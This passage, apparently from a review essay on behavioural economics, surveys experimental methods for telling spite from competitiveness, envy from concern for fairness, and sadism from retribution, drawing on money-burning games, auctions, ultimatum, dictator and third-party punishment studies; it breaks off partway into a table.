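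If she values being one coin ahead as much as having one more coin herself (k = 1), she makes the same choices as a spiteful man with σ = 0.5. A researcher could solve the problem posed by fixed-total contests by varying the two payoffs separately, but that would not help here because the two formulas rank all pairs of payoffs the same way.

Very strong spite is an exception. The fraction k/(1 + k) is always below 1, so this kind of competitor would never pay one coin to destroy one coin. Her lead would stay the same and she would be a coin poorer. A spiteful person with σ = 1.5 would do it. (Someone who compares by ratio might do it too, because 9 coins against 4 is a better ratio than 10 against 5.)

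Jeon and Mago (2026), in *The Dark Side of Human Decision-Making*, review experiments in which people can destroy each other's money. In almost all of them, the destruction costs the destroyer less than the victim. The one exception they found is a group experiment by Müller and colleagues, in which the destroyer lost as much as each of the others. Almost nobody in that experiment destroyed anything when the instructions presented the money as common property, but the wording may explain that.

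Some economists call people who care about relative payoffs "competitive" and others call them "spiteful", as Cabeza and Decancq (2023) note in *Social preferences and information about effort and luck*. MacCrimmon and Messick (1976) separated the two motives, defining aggression as minimizing the other person's payoff and competition as maximizing the difference between one's own payoff and the other's. Suppose someone can choose 10 for herself and 5 for the other person, or 6 and 3. A pure competitor takes the first option because the gap is larger, and a pure aggressor takes the second because the other person gets less. But most people also want money for themselves, which makes the motives harder to distinguish. Mixing enough self-interest into aggression produces the formula m − σo, where m is one's own payoff, o is the other's, and σ is below 1. The same formula describes a self-interested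 competitor.

### The Equality Equivalence Test

Kerschbamer (2015), in *The geometry of distributional preferences and a non-parametric identification approach*, proposed the Equality Equivalence Test, which sorts people by their attitude to another person's payoff. It does not require a particular formula, only four assumptions about the chooser:

- They can rank all pairs of payoffs consistently, and the ranking has no sudden jumps.
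- If the other person's payoff stays the same, they prefer more money for themselves.
- Whether they want the other person to have more, want them to have less, or don't care depends only on who is ahead.
- If both people have the same amount, they would rather both had more.

The chooser then makes ten choices between an equal split and an unequal one. In the version that Kerschbamer ran, the equal split was always 10 euros each. In one list of five choices, the unequal option gave the other person 13 euros, which put the chooser behind. In the other list it gave the other person 7 euros, which put the chooser ahead. The chooser's own payoff in the unequal option rose from 8 to 12 euros down each list. (In Kerschbamer's notation, the equal payoff is e = 10, the gap is g = 3, the step is s = 1, and there are t = 2 steps on either side of 10.)

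For a chooser with σ = 0.5, the equal split is worth 10 − 0.5 × 10 = 5. The table gives the value of each unequal option.

| Own payoff in the unequal option | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value if the other gets 13 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| Value if the other gets 7 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 6.5 | 7.5 | 8.5 |

When the unequal option gives the other person 13 euros, this chooser takes it only if she gets at least 12. She turns down 11, giving up one euro to stop the other person from gaining three. When the unequal option gives the other person 7 euros, she accepts as little as 9 for herself, giving up one euro to make the other person lose three.

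Kerschbamer turns the two switching points into scores. The x-score, for being behind, is 3.5 minus the row in the first list where the chooser first takes the unequal option. The y-score, for being ahead, is the corresponding row in the second list minus 3.5. Negative scores indicate ill will and positive scores indicate goodwill. This chooser switches in row 5 of the first list and row 2 of the second, so both scores are −1.5. Under the spite formula, these scores place σ between one third and two thirds.

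The competitor with k = 1 gets the same scores, as the algebra predicts. Someone who cares about who is ahead, but not by how much, might get them too. Suppose a man values being ahead at 1.5 euros and being behind at minus 1.5 euros, whatever the size of the gap. He refuses 8 euros against 7 but takes 9 against 7, and he refuses 11 against 13 but takes 12 against 13. He violates the first assumption, because his ranking of outcomes jumps when the lead switches from one person to the other, but his ten choices don't reveal this.

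The signs of the two attitudes give nine types:

| | Ahead: wants the other to have less | Ahead: doesn't care | Ahead: wants the other to have more |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Behind: wants the other to have less** | Spiteful or competitive | Envious | Inequality averse |
| **Behind: doesn't care** | Kick-down | Selfish | Maximin (helps whoever has least) |
| **Behind: wants the other to have more** | Equality averse | Kiss-up | Altruistic |

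Envy therefore has its own type, while spite and competitiveness share one. Kerschbamer notes that the assumptions rule out extreme forms of spite. Under the formula m − σo, if the chooser and the other person each have z euros, the chooser's utility is (1 − σ)z, which rises with z only if σ is below 1. The last assumption thus excludes exactly the spiteful people whose choices would differ from a margin competitor's. Kerschbamer could not have identified them from the ten choices anyway, because anyone with σ above two thirds gives the same ten answers.

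Kerschbamer ran the test at the University of Innsbruck in 2009 with 96 choosers, each paired with a passive stranger. One randomly drawn choice determined what both people earned, and the experimenters could not link choices to names. Of the 92 choosers who answered consistently, about two thirds made choices that fit altruism, about a quarter fit some form of inequality aversion, and under 7% fit spite.

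Some of the apparently spiteful choosers may have been selfish. Each list includes a choice in which the chooser gets 10 euros either way, so a selfish person doesn't care which option they pick. If they pick the worse option for the other person in both lists, they get two scores of −0.5, which count as spiteful. Almost half of the 92 made choices consistent with selfishness. Kerschbamer suggests using smaller steps around the middle of the list, which would reduce this error.

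Krawczyk and Le Lec (2021), in *How to elicit distributional preferences*, later modified the test to check the assumption that only being ahead or behind matters. The assumption generally held, and they found a similar mix of types. They also ran a version without real payments. Cabeza and Decancq report that people in that version seemed slightly more altruistic and that their answers varied more. The modified test supports the classification, but it cannot help separate spiteful people from margin competitors within the spiteful type, because both satisfy the assumption.

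### Harm that leaves the comparison alone

A competitor cares about a rival's loss only because it changes how the two compare, so a researcher can test for spite by looking for harm that does not affect the comparison. This requires knowing what the competitor is comparing.

If competitive people care about rank, a researcher can test for spite by offering them a chance to do harm that leaves the ranking unchanged. *Spite vs. risk* (Kirchkamp and Mill, 2019) included choices of this kind in an experiment with 244 people in Jena. In one, the chooser could take 100 points and leave the other person 85, or give up as many as 15 points to push the other down as far as 50. The chooser was ahead under every option, so someone who cared only about rank had no reason to give up points.

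A margin competitor did have a reason to give up 15 points, because doing so could increase the lead from 15 points to 35. This trade is worthwhile if k is above 0.75, which corresponds to a σ above three sevenths. A spiteful person would start to make the trade at the same σ. Keeping rank fixed therefore excludes only competitors who care about rank.

Kirchkamp and Mill gave each person six sets of options like this. Only 18% harmed the other person in any set, and 12% paid to do it. These figures probably overstate spite, because the chooser started behind in two sets and level in two others. Kirchkamp and Mill acknowledge that inequality aversion or a wish for relative gain could explain harm in those four.

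Excluding margin competitors as well requires a harm that does not affect the contest's score. Suppose two salesmen compete over their monthly sales, and one can pay 5 euros to have the other's parking space moved to the far end of the lot. The sales figures stay the same, so competition over sales cannot explain why he would pay.

A spite questionnaire by Marcus and colleagues, which Kirchkamp and Mill also used, has an item of this type. It asks whether people sometimes slow down at a checkout when the next customer seems to be rushing them. They gain nothing by slowing down, though they may be annoyed at being rushed. Another item asks whether they would rather nobody in a class got extra credit than see others get more of it than they do, which sounds more like concern about relative standing. The questionnaire averages the answers to all 17 items, so the score mixes the two motives.

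Changing the good at stake does not distinguish spite from competitiveness in someone who compares overall well-being. In Russell's example, Alice measures her well-being against Bob's, so anything that makes Bob miserable increases her lead.

A researcher can also change the victim, because a competitor gains nothing by hurting a bystander. Jauernig, Uhl and Luetge (2016), in *Competition-induced punishment of winners and losers*, had pairs of people race to solve calculations and then let them burn part of another participant's money. They varied the victim to see whether people targeted their own opponent, the opposing group or anyone. Losers' money was burned mainly by particularly dominant winners and, to a lesser degree, by frustrated fellow losers. Winners and losers both burned winners' money, in equal amounts according to Jeon and Mago.

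Each race had only one winner, so a winner who burned another winner's money was not hurting the person they had just raced. Rivalry within the pair cannot explain the burning, but a wish to be the richest person in the room still could, since burning anyone's money would help with that.

Harming bystanders is stronger evidence of spite than sparing them would be of competitiveness, because someone who hurts only a rival may want to win or may hate that one person.

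Finally, the harm can come after the contest has ended. The saleswoman who was glad about her rival's bad month stops caring once the contest closes, while a spiteful colleague would still enjoy his next bad month. *Spite and preemptive retaliation after tournaments* (Jauernig and Uhl, 2019) studied whether former contestants would destroy each other's money. Players could visibly commit not to do so, so that nobody had to fear them. People destroyed the money of uncommitted players more often, which suggests that fear was one motive. But they also destroyed the money of committed players, which Jauernig and Uhl treat as evidence of spite.

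Competitiveness could still explain these attacks, because burning changed players' final earnings, which they may have treated as another contest. Jauernig and Uhl found that participants burned a substantial amount of money when they saw the situation as competitive. In a cleaner experiment, researchers would announce the final ranking, pay out all the money, rule out a rematch, and only then let players harm each other in a way that had nothing to do with money.

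### Other reasons for burning money

Most money-burning experiments were not designed to tell spite from competitiveness, and many of them leave other explanations open too. *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others' Incomes?* (Zizzo and Oswald, 2001) reports the original experiment, run mainly at the University of Warwick. The 116 participants, in groups of four, first built up money by betting. Two members of each group had more to bet with and later received a large gift, only because their surnames came first in the alphabet. Everyone could then pay to destroy the others' money, at between 0.02 and 0.25 of a unit for each unit destroyed.

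Nobody could earn anything by burning, yet 62.5% of the players did it, and the average player lost 48.7% of their earnings. Players were about as likely to burn when it was expensive as when it was cheap, although they destroyed less at the highest price.

The spite formula does not explain whom players targeted. Under m − σo, destroying a coin is worth the same whoever owns it, but players tended to burn the richest group member's money most. Players who had not received the gift also burned gift money more than money won by betting. Resentment of an undeserved advantage explains these choices better than a general wish to harm.

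Some players may have burned money because they misunderstood the game, so in about half of the sessions Zizzo and Oswald explained aloud that burning could not earn anyone money. Among players who seemed to understand the instructions, 58% burned money with this explanation and 67% without it. But the average amount destroyed was higher with the explanation, so confusion cannot account for most of the burning.

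Another possibility is that players burned other players' money because they expected others to burn theirs. In *Fear the Evil Eye*, Zizzo reduced this motive by carrying out the decisions of only one randomly chosen player. If a player's own decision counted, nobody else's did, so there was nothing to retaliate against. Almost half of the players still burned money.

The joy-of-destruction game removes the unequal start. Two anonymous players have the same amount of money, at least on average, and each can destroy some of the other's. Jeon and Mago describe the first version, by Abbink and Sadrieh, in which destruction was free. Players destroyed money 8.5% of the time when the victim would know who had done it, and nearly 40% of the time when a random draw might have been responsible. Abbink and Herrmann later ran a single-round version in which players paid a fifth of the amount they destroyed,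 and found corresponding rates of 10% and 25.8%.

Jeon and Mago say that anonymity in this game prevents social comparison and status seeking, which seems too strong. Nobody else will admire the winner, but a player can still compare the two amounts in private. Because the players start level, destroying the other's money improves a player's rank and margin, so competitive people have as much reason to do it as spiteful ones.

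Staněk, Krčál and Čellárová (2025), in *Money burning is driven by reciprocity rather than spite*, explicitly count both the wish to harm others and the wish to beat them as spite. Their experiment separates these two motives, taken together, from other motives. They gave 300 students in the Czech Republic 60 crowns each and, in the standard game, let them burn 30 crowns of a partner's money for free. Each student also said whether they would burn if the partner had burned, and if the partner had not. In another part, the student had only 30 crowns and could burn the money of a richer partner who made no decision.

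| Type | If the partner burned | If the partner did not | If the partner was richer and inactive | Share of students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nice | Doesn't burn | Doesn't burn | Doesn't burn | 45.3% |
| Reciprocal | Burns | Doesn't burn | Doesn't burn | 45% |
| Inequality averse | Burns | Doesn't burn | Burns | 6% |
| Spiteful or competitive | Burns | Burns | Burns | 1.7% |

Only about 5 of the 300 students burned every time, so the two motives together were rare in this group. Of the 8.6% who burned in the standard game, only about one in five burned every time, and more than half were reciprocal. Staněk and colleagues found no significant difference between open and hidden burning, although they had a 93% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one Abbink and Herrmann reported.

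Burning was free, so a selfish student had no reason to prefer either option and might have chosen on a whim. But a student who flipped a coin for all four choices would burn every time in only 1 case out of 16. Most of the other patterns fit no type, and only 2% of the students produced one of those.

A simpler way to remove the fear of attack is to let only one player destroy. Jeon and Mago list four games of this kind, with destruction rates of 0%, 4%, 11% and 15.5%. In the game with the 0% rate, players could pay to wipe out a partner's earnings and leave the partner unable to strike back. When both players could do this, the rate was 77.8%. Spiteful and competitive players would have had a reason to attack in either version, so fear seems to explain nearly all of the destruction when both could attack.

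The experiment itself may also encourage people to destroy money. Müller and colleagues found that people destroyed much less when they had something else to do. Some people may also like affecting others, whether for good or bad. In a study of herders in Namibia, 16% of those who destroyed money also gave more than the median to a common fund.

Being watched also affects how often people destroy money, though not in a simple way. Jeon and Mago describe an experiment by Vorlaufer with 480 people in rural Namibia. The share who destroyed money was 15.8% when participants had to tell the experimenter what they had chosen, 29.8% when they were anonymous only to each other, and 19.4% when they were completely anonymous. This suggests that embarrassment in front of the experimenter wasn't the main restraint, because complete anonymity didn't produce the highest rate.

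### Bidding to raise a rival's price

In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid, so a loser can hurt the winner by bidding more. Suppose a painting is worth 50 to Eve and 80 to Frank. If both bid what it is worth to them, Frank wins, pays 50 and gains 30. If Eve bids 75 instead, Frank still wins but pays 75 and gains only 5. But Eve takes a risk, because if Frank bids only 60, she has to pay 60 for a painting worth 50 to her.

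A method by Kimbrough and Reiss, which Kirchkamp and Mill adapted, removes this risk. After each auction, the losers learned the winning bid and could raise their own bids up to that amount. Raising a bid could change how much the winner paid but not who won. A loser who cared only about winning therefore had no reason to do it, but a margin competitor did, because a higher price reduced the winner's profit.

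Kirchkamp and Mill compared this measure with the questionnaire and their own sets of options. They calculated Cronbach's alpha, which is close to 1 when the same people score high on several measures and close to 0 when the measures are unrelated. For the three measures together it was only 0.118, so a person who looks spiteful on one may well not look spiteful on another. The questionnaire and the sets of options were each fairly consistent internally, at 0.863 and 0.707, so careless answers are unlikely to explain the disagreement. The results may differ because each measure contains a different mixture of spite, envy and competitiveness.

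Caution can also look like spite. In a first-price auction, the winner pays their own bid, and people often bid more than a selfish bidder with no fear of risk would. In theory, if there are two bidders and every value from zero up to some maximum is equally likely, a bidder with spite weight σ offers

(1 + σ)/(2 + σ) × the value of the item.

For an item worth 80, a selfish bidder offers 40 and a spiteful bidder with σ = 0.5 offers 48. But a risk-averse selfish bidder would also offer more than 40, to reduce the chance of losing the item. Kirchkamp and Mill cite a proof by Morgan and colleagues that a risk-averse bidder and a spiteful one can follow the same bidding rule.

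They therefore also ran a second-price all-pay auction, in which the higher bidder gets the prize but both pay the lower bid. Risk aversion lowers bids in this auction, because losers pay too. Spite raises bids, except on items the bidder values very highly. The 138 people who played 15 rounds bid more than the selfish, risk-neutral prediction for most values and less for very high ones, which is the pattern expected from spite. The best-fitting σ was 0.664, while adding risk aversion to the selfish model did not improve the fit. Among the 106 people who played the first-price auction, risk aversion seemed to predict bids better.

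The all-pay result counts against caution as the explanation, but it doesn't rule out competitiveness. In the model, σ applies only to the loser, who dislikes the winner's profit. A competitor who hates finishing behind, or someone who is merely envious, would dislike it too.

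## Telling envy from concern for fairness

An envious person and a fair-minded one act alike when they have less than others. In Fehr and Schmidt's formula, both have a positive α, the weight on having less, but only the fair-minded person has a positive β, the weight on having more. A positive β affects choices only when someone who has more could give some of it up. Researchers therefore cannot tell envy from concern for fairness by observing only the refusals and complaints of people who have less.

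### Refusing a low offer

Much of the evidence on refusals comes from the ultimatum game. One player, the proposer, suggests how to divide a sum of money with another, the responder. If the responder accepts, they divide it as proposed, and if the responder rejects, neither gets anything. Someone who cared only about money would accept any positive offer, but many people reject low ones. Proposers often expect this. *Social Preferences*, a review of the field by Fehr and Charness (2024), reports that responders end up with about 40% of the money on average.

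In the dictator game, one player, the dictator, divides the money and the other must accept the split, so fear of rejection cannot explain a generous gift. Dictators typically give away about 20% of the money.

Suppose the proposer offers 8 of 20 euros and keeps 12. Rejecting is worth 0 to any responder, since both players get nothing. Accepting is worth 8 − 4α to a responder who dislikes being behind, because the gap is 4 euros. It is worth 8 − 12σ to a spiteful responder, because the proposer keeps 12 euros. The table gives the weight at which each responder starts to reject.

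| Offer | Proposer keeps | Fair or envious responder rejects if α is above | Spiteful responder rejects if σ is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 6 | 14 | 0.75 | 0.43 |
| 8 | 12 | 2 | 0.67 |

β appears nowhere in these calculations. As *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment* points out, a strong enough dislike of being behind explains the rejections by itself.

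Researchers have often called rejecting unfair offers "altruistic punishment", on the theory that it teaches proposers to treat others better. Brethel-Haurwitz, Stoycos and colleagues (2016), in *Is costly punishment altruistic?*, tested this theory and found that extraordinarily altruistic adults punished unfair offers no more often than other people did. *Rejection of unfair offers in the ultimatum game* also disputes the idea that rejecting unfair offers and being generous come from a single preference for fairness.

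### Combining the two games

If rejections alone are ambiguous, a researcher can look at how the same person divides the money when given the power to do so. *Fair and unfair punishers coexist in the Ultimatum Game* (Brañas-Garza, Espín and colleagues, 2014) reports two studies that did this. In one, a representative sample of 754 adults from a city played at home. In the other, 623 first-year university students played in a laboratory.

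Everyone played both games, with 20 euros at stake in each. As responders, they said in advance whether they would accept 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 euros. One participant in ten received real payment.

In the city, 45% of people would accept nothing less than an equal split, compared with 19% of the students. Among the people who held out for an equal split, 70% of those in the city and 72% of the students gave away exactly half when they were dictators. But 17% of those in the city (roughly 58 people) and 15% of the students (roughly 18) gave nothing.

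People who gave something, but less than half, were the least likely to reject unequal offers. Those who gave half and those who gave nothing both rejected more often, at rates that did not differ significantly. This suggests that the rejecters included at least two kinds of people.

Brañas-Garza and colleagues conclude that giving nothing while also rejecting a positive offer is "an unequivocal symptom of competitive spite". A selfish person would give nothing but accept any positive offer, and a fair-minded person would reject unequal offers but also share.

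### Three choosers and three choices

This conclusion is too strong, because envy predicts the same two choices. The table shows what each option is worth to a fair-minded chooser, an envious one and a spiteful one in three situations. In the first, the chooser receives an offer of 8 euros out of 20. In the second, the chooser divides 20 euros as a dictator. In the third, the chooser has 10 euros while another person has 4, and can pay 10 cents to destroy the other person's money.

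| Choice | Fair (α = 3, β = 0.6) | Envious (α = 3, β = 0) | Spiteful (σ = 0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept 8 of 20, or reject | −4 or 0: rejects | −4 or 0: rejects | −0.4 or 0: rejects |
| Keep all 20, or give half | 8 or 10: gives half | 20 or 10: keeps all | 20 or 3: keeps all |
| Leave 10 and 4 alone, or pay 0.10 to cut the 4 to 0 | 6.4 or 3.96: leaves it | 10 or 9.9: leaves it | 7.2 or 9.9: pays |

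The dictator game identifies the fair-minded chooser, but the envious and spiteful choosers act the same way in it. They act differently when they can spend 10 cents to destroy the other person's money. The envious chooser is already ahead and has no reason to spend it, while the spiteful chooser does because the other person's loss is worth 2.80 euros to them.

An α of 3 is unusually high. *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates* (Nunnari and Pozzi, 2022) combined 289 estimates from 40 articles and found an average α of 0.467 and an average β of 0.331. But under the formula, anyone who rejects 8 euros out of 20 because of inequality must have an α above 2, so the example describes someone who would count as a rejecter in the two studies.

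Part of the disagreement is about words. Brañas-Garza and colleagues describe a spiteful responder as someone who would rather both players got nothing than end up below the proposer. That describes envy equally well. The distinction still matters to anyone worse off than the chooser, because a spiteful person would accept a loss to harm them, while an envious person would leave them alone.

Paying to destroy the 4 euros would not prove spite either, since a competitor that puts a weight of about 2.3 on the size of its lead would do the same.

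Some people who care about fairness would also reject low offers and give nothing, because the formula predicts a gift only if β is above 0.5. Someone with α = 3 and β = 0.3 would reject an offer of 8 euros and then keep all 20. That β is close to the average that Nunnari and Pozzi found.

A cheap chance to help would reveal this weaker concern. Suppose the chooser again has 10 euros and the other person 4, but can now pay 10 cents to raise the other person to 9.90. With β = 0.3, paying raises the value from 8.2 to 9.9, so this chooser pays, as would anyone with a β above one sixtieth under the formula. The envious and spiteful choosers both refuse.

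The Equality Equivalence Test treats envy as a separate type, but Fehr and Charness group it with spite when they compile the test's results. In broad samples from Denmark, Germany and the United States, 23% to 68% of people were averse to inequality in both directions, while 8% to 14% were envious or spiteful. The inequality-averse group was about three to six times as large as the other. Among the rejecters in the 2014 studies, those who gave half outnumbered those who gave nothing by four or five to one, so a person who refuses an unequal offer is more likely to be fair-minded than envious or spiteful.

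*Experimental Insights on Anti-Social Behavior* (Karakostas, Tran and Zizzo, 2022) combined 93 studies with 22,200 participants, who reduced someone else's earnings in about 30% of the decisions where they could. In money-burning games, players who received less money from the experimenters destroyed other players' money more often. Envy and concern for fairness both predict this, but the spite formula does not, because it does not depend on who is ahead. A researcher could measure spite separately from envy by counting only the destruction by players who were already ahead of their victims.

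Comparisons of written answers also need to cover both users who have less than others and users who have more. People probably ask for advice about a colleague's bonus more often when it is bigger than their own. If so, most of the comparisons would concern users who have less, and a fair-minded rater and an envious one could agree on nearly all of them. A researcher could add questions from users who received the larger bonus by mistake. One answer might suggest asking the manager to correct the mistake, another keeping quiet, and a third getting the colleague's smaller bonus canceled. The third would appeal to neither the fair-minded rater nor the envious one.

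### Punishing for someone else

Another way to separate the rejecters is to see whether they punish unfairness toward strangers. In *Behavioural Differences and Neural Substrates of Altruistic and Spiteful Punishment*, Yamagishi, Li and colleagues (2017) had 453 residents of the Tokyo suburbs play an ultimatum game and a third-party punishment game. In the second game, each participant watched one person divide 1,500 yen with another and could then pay to fine the divider, who lost 4 yen for every yen the participant spent.

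In the ultimatum game, 263 people rejected at least one offer of a third of the money or less. Of these, 144 also paid to fine unfair dividers when they were bystanders, and 119 fined nobody. Yamagishi and colleagues call the first group altruistic punishers and the second group spiteful punishers. They reason that a bystander has no relationship with the divider and so no spiteful reason to impose a fine.

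They then compared how cooperative and generous people were in seven other games, using a score with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The altruistic punishers averaged 0.35 and the spiteful punishers −0.33. As a single group, the rejecters scored almost the same as the people who never rejected an offer, so a researcher who looked only at the ultimatum game would have missed the difference between the two kinds of punishers.

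These results support the label "altruistic" better than "spiteful". Under the spite formula, anyone with σ above one quarter gains by paying for the fine, whoever the victim is, and the chooser with σ = 0.7 would gain 1.8 for each yen spent. Someone spiteful enough to reject 400 yen out of 1,500 would have a σ above 0.36, so they would pay too. By this definition, many spiteful people would count as altruistic punishers, although the generosity of that group suggests few of them were spiteful.

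The 119 who fined nobody may have been selfish people who dislike getting a bad deal. The reported averages imply a score of about −0.29 for the 129 people who neither rejected nor fined, so the supposedly spiteful group was hardly less generous than those 129. Envy would also fit the group's behavior, since an envious bystander would fine a divider only if the divider had more than the bystander.

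Yamagishi and colleagues also scanned the participants' brains. The left caudate nucleus, which helps process rewards, was somewhat larger in the spiteful punishers, and the researchers suggest that these people enjoy seeing their target suffer. But we can't tell from the size of a brain region whether someone who rejected an offer enjoyed the proposer's loss or the end of an insulting gap between the payoffs. Yamagishi and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet directly shown that a larger caudate is more active during punishment.

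*Individual differences in motives for costly punishment* (Claessens, Atkinson and Raihani, 2026) used more situations. In the study, 2,010 people in the United Kingdom and the United States played six games in which another player might take 20 pence from someone. The participant could then pay 10 pence to reduce that player's money by 30 pence, or by only 10 pence in one of the games.

Two of the games help distinguish envy from concern for fairness. In one, a theft left the participant with 50 pence and the thief with 70. In the other, the thief robbed a third person, after which the thief had 90 pence, the victim had 50 and the participant had 100. An envious participant has a reason to punish the first thief but not the second, who has less than the participant. Someone who wants everybody's payoffs to be more equal has a reason to punish both.

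| Pattern over all twelve decisions | People |
|---|---|
| Punished only the thief who got ahead of them | 129 |
| Punished that thief and the one who robbed a third person | 136 |
| Punished whenever it improved their relative position | 4 |
| Never punished | 873 |
| Fit one of the other patterns in the study | 52 |
| Fit none exactly | 816 |

Envy looks about as common as concern for fairness on these figures, but the first row would also include anyone who is fair-minded as Fehr and Schmidt define it. The only gaps their formula counts are those between a person and each of the others. In the third-party game, the participant starts 10 pence ahead of the thief and 50 ahead of the victim. Paying 10 pence to fine the thief changes those leads to 30 and 40. The participant's total lead grows from 60 to 70 at a cost of 10 pence, so the formula gives a fair-minded participant no reason to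 punish.

The 129 may therefore include people who would happily share when ahead. Their punishment choices cannot identify them, because β shows in what people give up for those who have less. In a later survey, Claessens and colleagues asked the participants to divide money with a stranger. Those who gave more were more likely either to punish in the egalitarian way or never to punish.

The four people in the third row behaved exactly as the spiteful chooser with σ = 0.7 would. Claessens and colleagues also mention people who punished in all twelve cases, even when spending 10 pence removed only 10 pence. Either a σ above 1 or careless clicking would explain this. The results also call for caution because 38% of participants did not believe their decisions affected anyone's real earnings.

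### People who invoke fairness only when behind

Some people demand equality when they have less and defend inequality when they have more. The impatient participants in *Short- and long-run goals in ultimatum bargaining* (Espín, Exadaktylos and colleagues, 2015) came close to this. The study measured how strongly 713 residents of Granada preferred a smaller sum soon to a larger one later. Compared with the most patient people, the most impatient demanded about 6% more of the money as responders and offered about 4% less as proposers.

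Impatient players were more likely to both make low offers and refuse them, which Espín and colleagues attribute to spite. They show that impatience reduced the other player's expected earnings without significantly changing the impatient player's own, which makes poor strategy a less likely explanation. But an envious player who also wants money would make and refuse low offers too.

Self-deception is harder to rule out. An employee might argue for equal bonuses after a bad year and for performance pay after a good one. He may resent anyone who earns more than he does, or he may sincerely believe in whichever rule favors him. A researcher could ask him to choose the rule before anyone knows who will earn more. If his judgment was merely biased, he should mostly accept the rule when it later costs him money, but if he is envious, he will try to enforce it only when he earns less than others.

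Asking someone to divide money between two strangers would show what he considers fair, but not how much he would give up for it. Fehr and Charness warn that such choices overstate the influence of fairness, because even selfish people can be fair when it costs them nothing. The evidence would have to include choices in which the same person has more than the other and must give up money to be fair.

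### Beliefs about what people deserve

Equality is a natural standard when an experimenter hands out money to strangers. When people have worked for the money, many of them use a different one. Fehr and Charness suggest replacing the other person's payoff in the formula with F, the amount the chooser regards as their own fair share:

u = m − α · max(F − m, 0) − β · max(m − F, 0).

Suppose a responder did three quarters of the work that produced 20 euros, and thinks 15 of them are rightly hers. The proposer offers 10. With α = 3, accepting is worth 10 − 3 × 5 = −5, so she rejects an equal split. A researcher who assumed that F was 10 could not explain her rejection by envy or a concern for fairness, since neither player would be behind. The researcher could explain it with the spite formula, but only with σ above 1, so her sense of fairness would look like extreme spite.

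The dictator game can lead to the opposite mistake of inferring a low β when someone keeps the whole 20 euros. If they earned the money, they may have a high β and see nothing unfair in keeping it. In two studies that Fehr and Charness describe, dictators took a larger share when they had earned the money or won the role in a quiz.

People also disagree about what earns a reward. Fehr and Charness describe an experiment by Cappelen and colleagues in which players invested money at randomly assigned rates of return and then divided the total. The researchers estimated that 43.5% of participants favored equal shares, 38.1% favored shares in proportion to each player's investment, and 18.4% thought players should keep whatever their own investment had earned, including the part due to luck. In a later study with a broader group of students, the estimate for equal shares was only 22.5%.

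To interpret a refusal, a researcher needs to know who produced what and which standard the person accepts. The researcher can test this by keeping the payoffs the same and changing how people earned them. If the responder who rejected 10 euros accepts it after doing only half the work, she objected to the mismatch between work and pay. A spiteful person would reject it in both cases.

People can also appeal to merit as an excuse, but there is some evidence on how often merit explains selfish behavior. Fehr and Charness report that people who acted selfishly when nobody had earned the money also acted very selfishly when somebody had. By contrast, about 60% of those averse to inequality took merit into account, for example by giving more to the better performer.

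### Comparing more than the money on the table

People who want equality may not want it in the sum the researcher measures. Stringhi (2026), in *Guilt and Fairness*, studied a game in which one player decides whether to trust another, who can then share the proceeds. When Stringhi doubled the first player's starting money, the second player shared 20.3% of the time instead of 44.1%. A researcher who ignored the starting money would think people had become more selfish. Stringhi attributes the change to a dislike of having less than others, since sharing with a richer player can leave the giver further behind.

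The same could happen in the ultimatum game. If the proposer already has 20 euros and the responder has none, an equal split of another 20 leaves them with 30 and 10. For a fair-minded responder with α = 3, accepting is worth 10 − 3 × 20 = −50 and rejecting is worth 0 − 3 × 20 = −60, so the responder would accept. An offer of 8 would leave them with 32 and 8, which is worth 8 − 3 × 24 = −64, so the responder would reject it, and an envious responder would make both choices the same way.

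A researcher could find which comparison matters to someone by varying what each person had beforehand and leaving the offers unchanged. They could also vary whom the participants know about, because a worker may compare his pay with a friend's at another firm and care little about a colleague's. Once the comparison is clear, the choices people make when they have more than the other person can separate envy from concern for fairness, as before.

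### Resentment of a real injustice

A person who has less may also have been wronged. Fehr and Charness describe an experiment by Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher in which proposers offered responders 2 and would keep 8 for themselves. When the proposer could have offered an equal split instead, 44% of responders rejected the offer, compared with 18% when the proposer had no alternative. The payoffs were the same in both cases, so a wish to punish an intentional wrong can explain the difference, but envy, spite and a dislike of unequal outcomes cannot.

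In a task where the experimenter had set the unequal shares, adults were less likely than children to refuse a smaller share. *Reward type influences adults' rejections of inequality* similarly suggests that this may be because there was no selfish proposer to blame.

Resentment of an opponent's decision may also inflate estimates of envy. Fehr and Charness report averages for α, which measures how much people mind being behind, from a slightly larger version of Nunnari and Pozzi's data. The average was 0.727 in games where players respond to each other but 0.266 in dictator games, where the chooser has no opponent's decision to resent. If resentment explains most of the difference, estimating α from ultimatum games alone would greatly overstate that aversion.

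Anger also makes rejections harder to interpret. *Social preferences trump emotions in human responses to unfair offers* contrasts two explanations of rejection. Responders may prefer that nobody gets anything, or anger may override their preferences. On the second explanation, a rejection is a kind of mistake, and a reward model should not treat it as evidence of what the person wants.

Outside the laboratory, the test is whether a person still objects once the unfairness is gone. Suppose an employee wants the firm to cancel a colleague's larger bonus because he believes the manager plays favorites. If he learns that the colleague earned it, a sincere complaint about fairness should fade, but envy could remain. He might also learn that favoritism had deprived someone in another department of a bonus, while he lost nothing himself. If he objects to that too, envy cannot be the whole explanation.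 Silence would be weaker evidence in the other direction, since people often don't object when others are treated unfairly.

Asking bystanders whether a complaint is justified may not show whether it comes from envy or concern for fairness. Fehr and Charness review several experiments in which most people judged merit by actual performance, even when they knew that one worker had been disadvantaged and would have done much better with equal opportunities. Most raters might therefore consider a worker envious for resenting a colleague's higher pay, even if the worker resents it because the colleague had better equipment. A researcher could give both workers the same equipment and see whether the resentment stops, even if the colleague still earns more.

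## Telling sadism from the wish to punish wrongdoing

After a real injustice, people often want the wrong put right and the wrongdoer to suffer. A sadist also wants someone to suffer, and the same punishment could satisfy either wish. But retribution depends on the wrong, so if a researcher changes the facts about it, a retributive person's behavior should change more than a sadist's. The comparison should also include deterrence, because it is the most respectable reason for hurting someone, and people may cite it when they have a different reason.

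The table gives what each motive predicts when one fact changes and the others stay the same.

| What changes | Sadism | Retribution | Deterrence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target turns out to be innocent | Still harms | Stops | Stops, unless others still believe the target is guilty |
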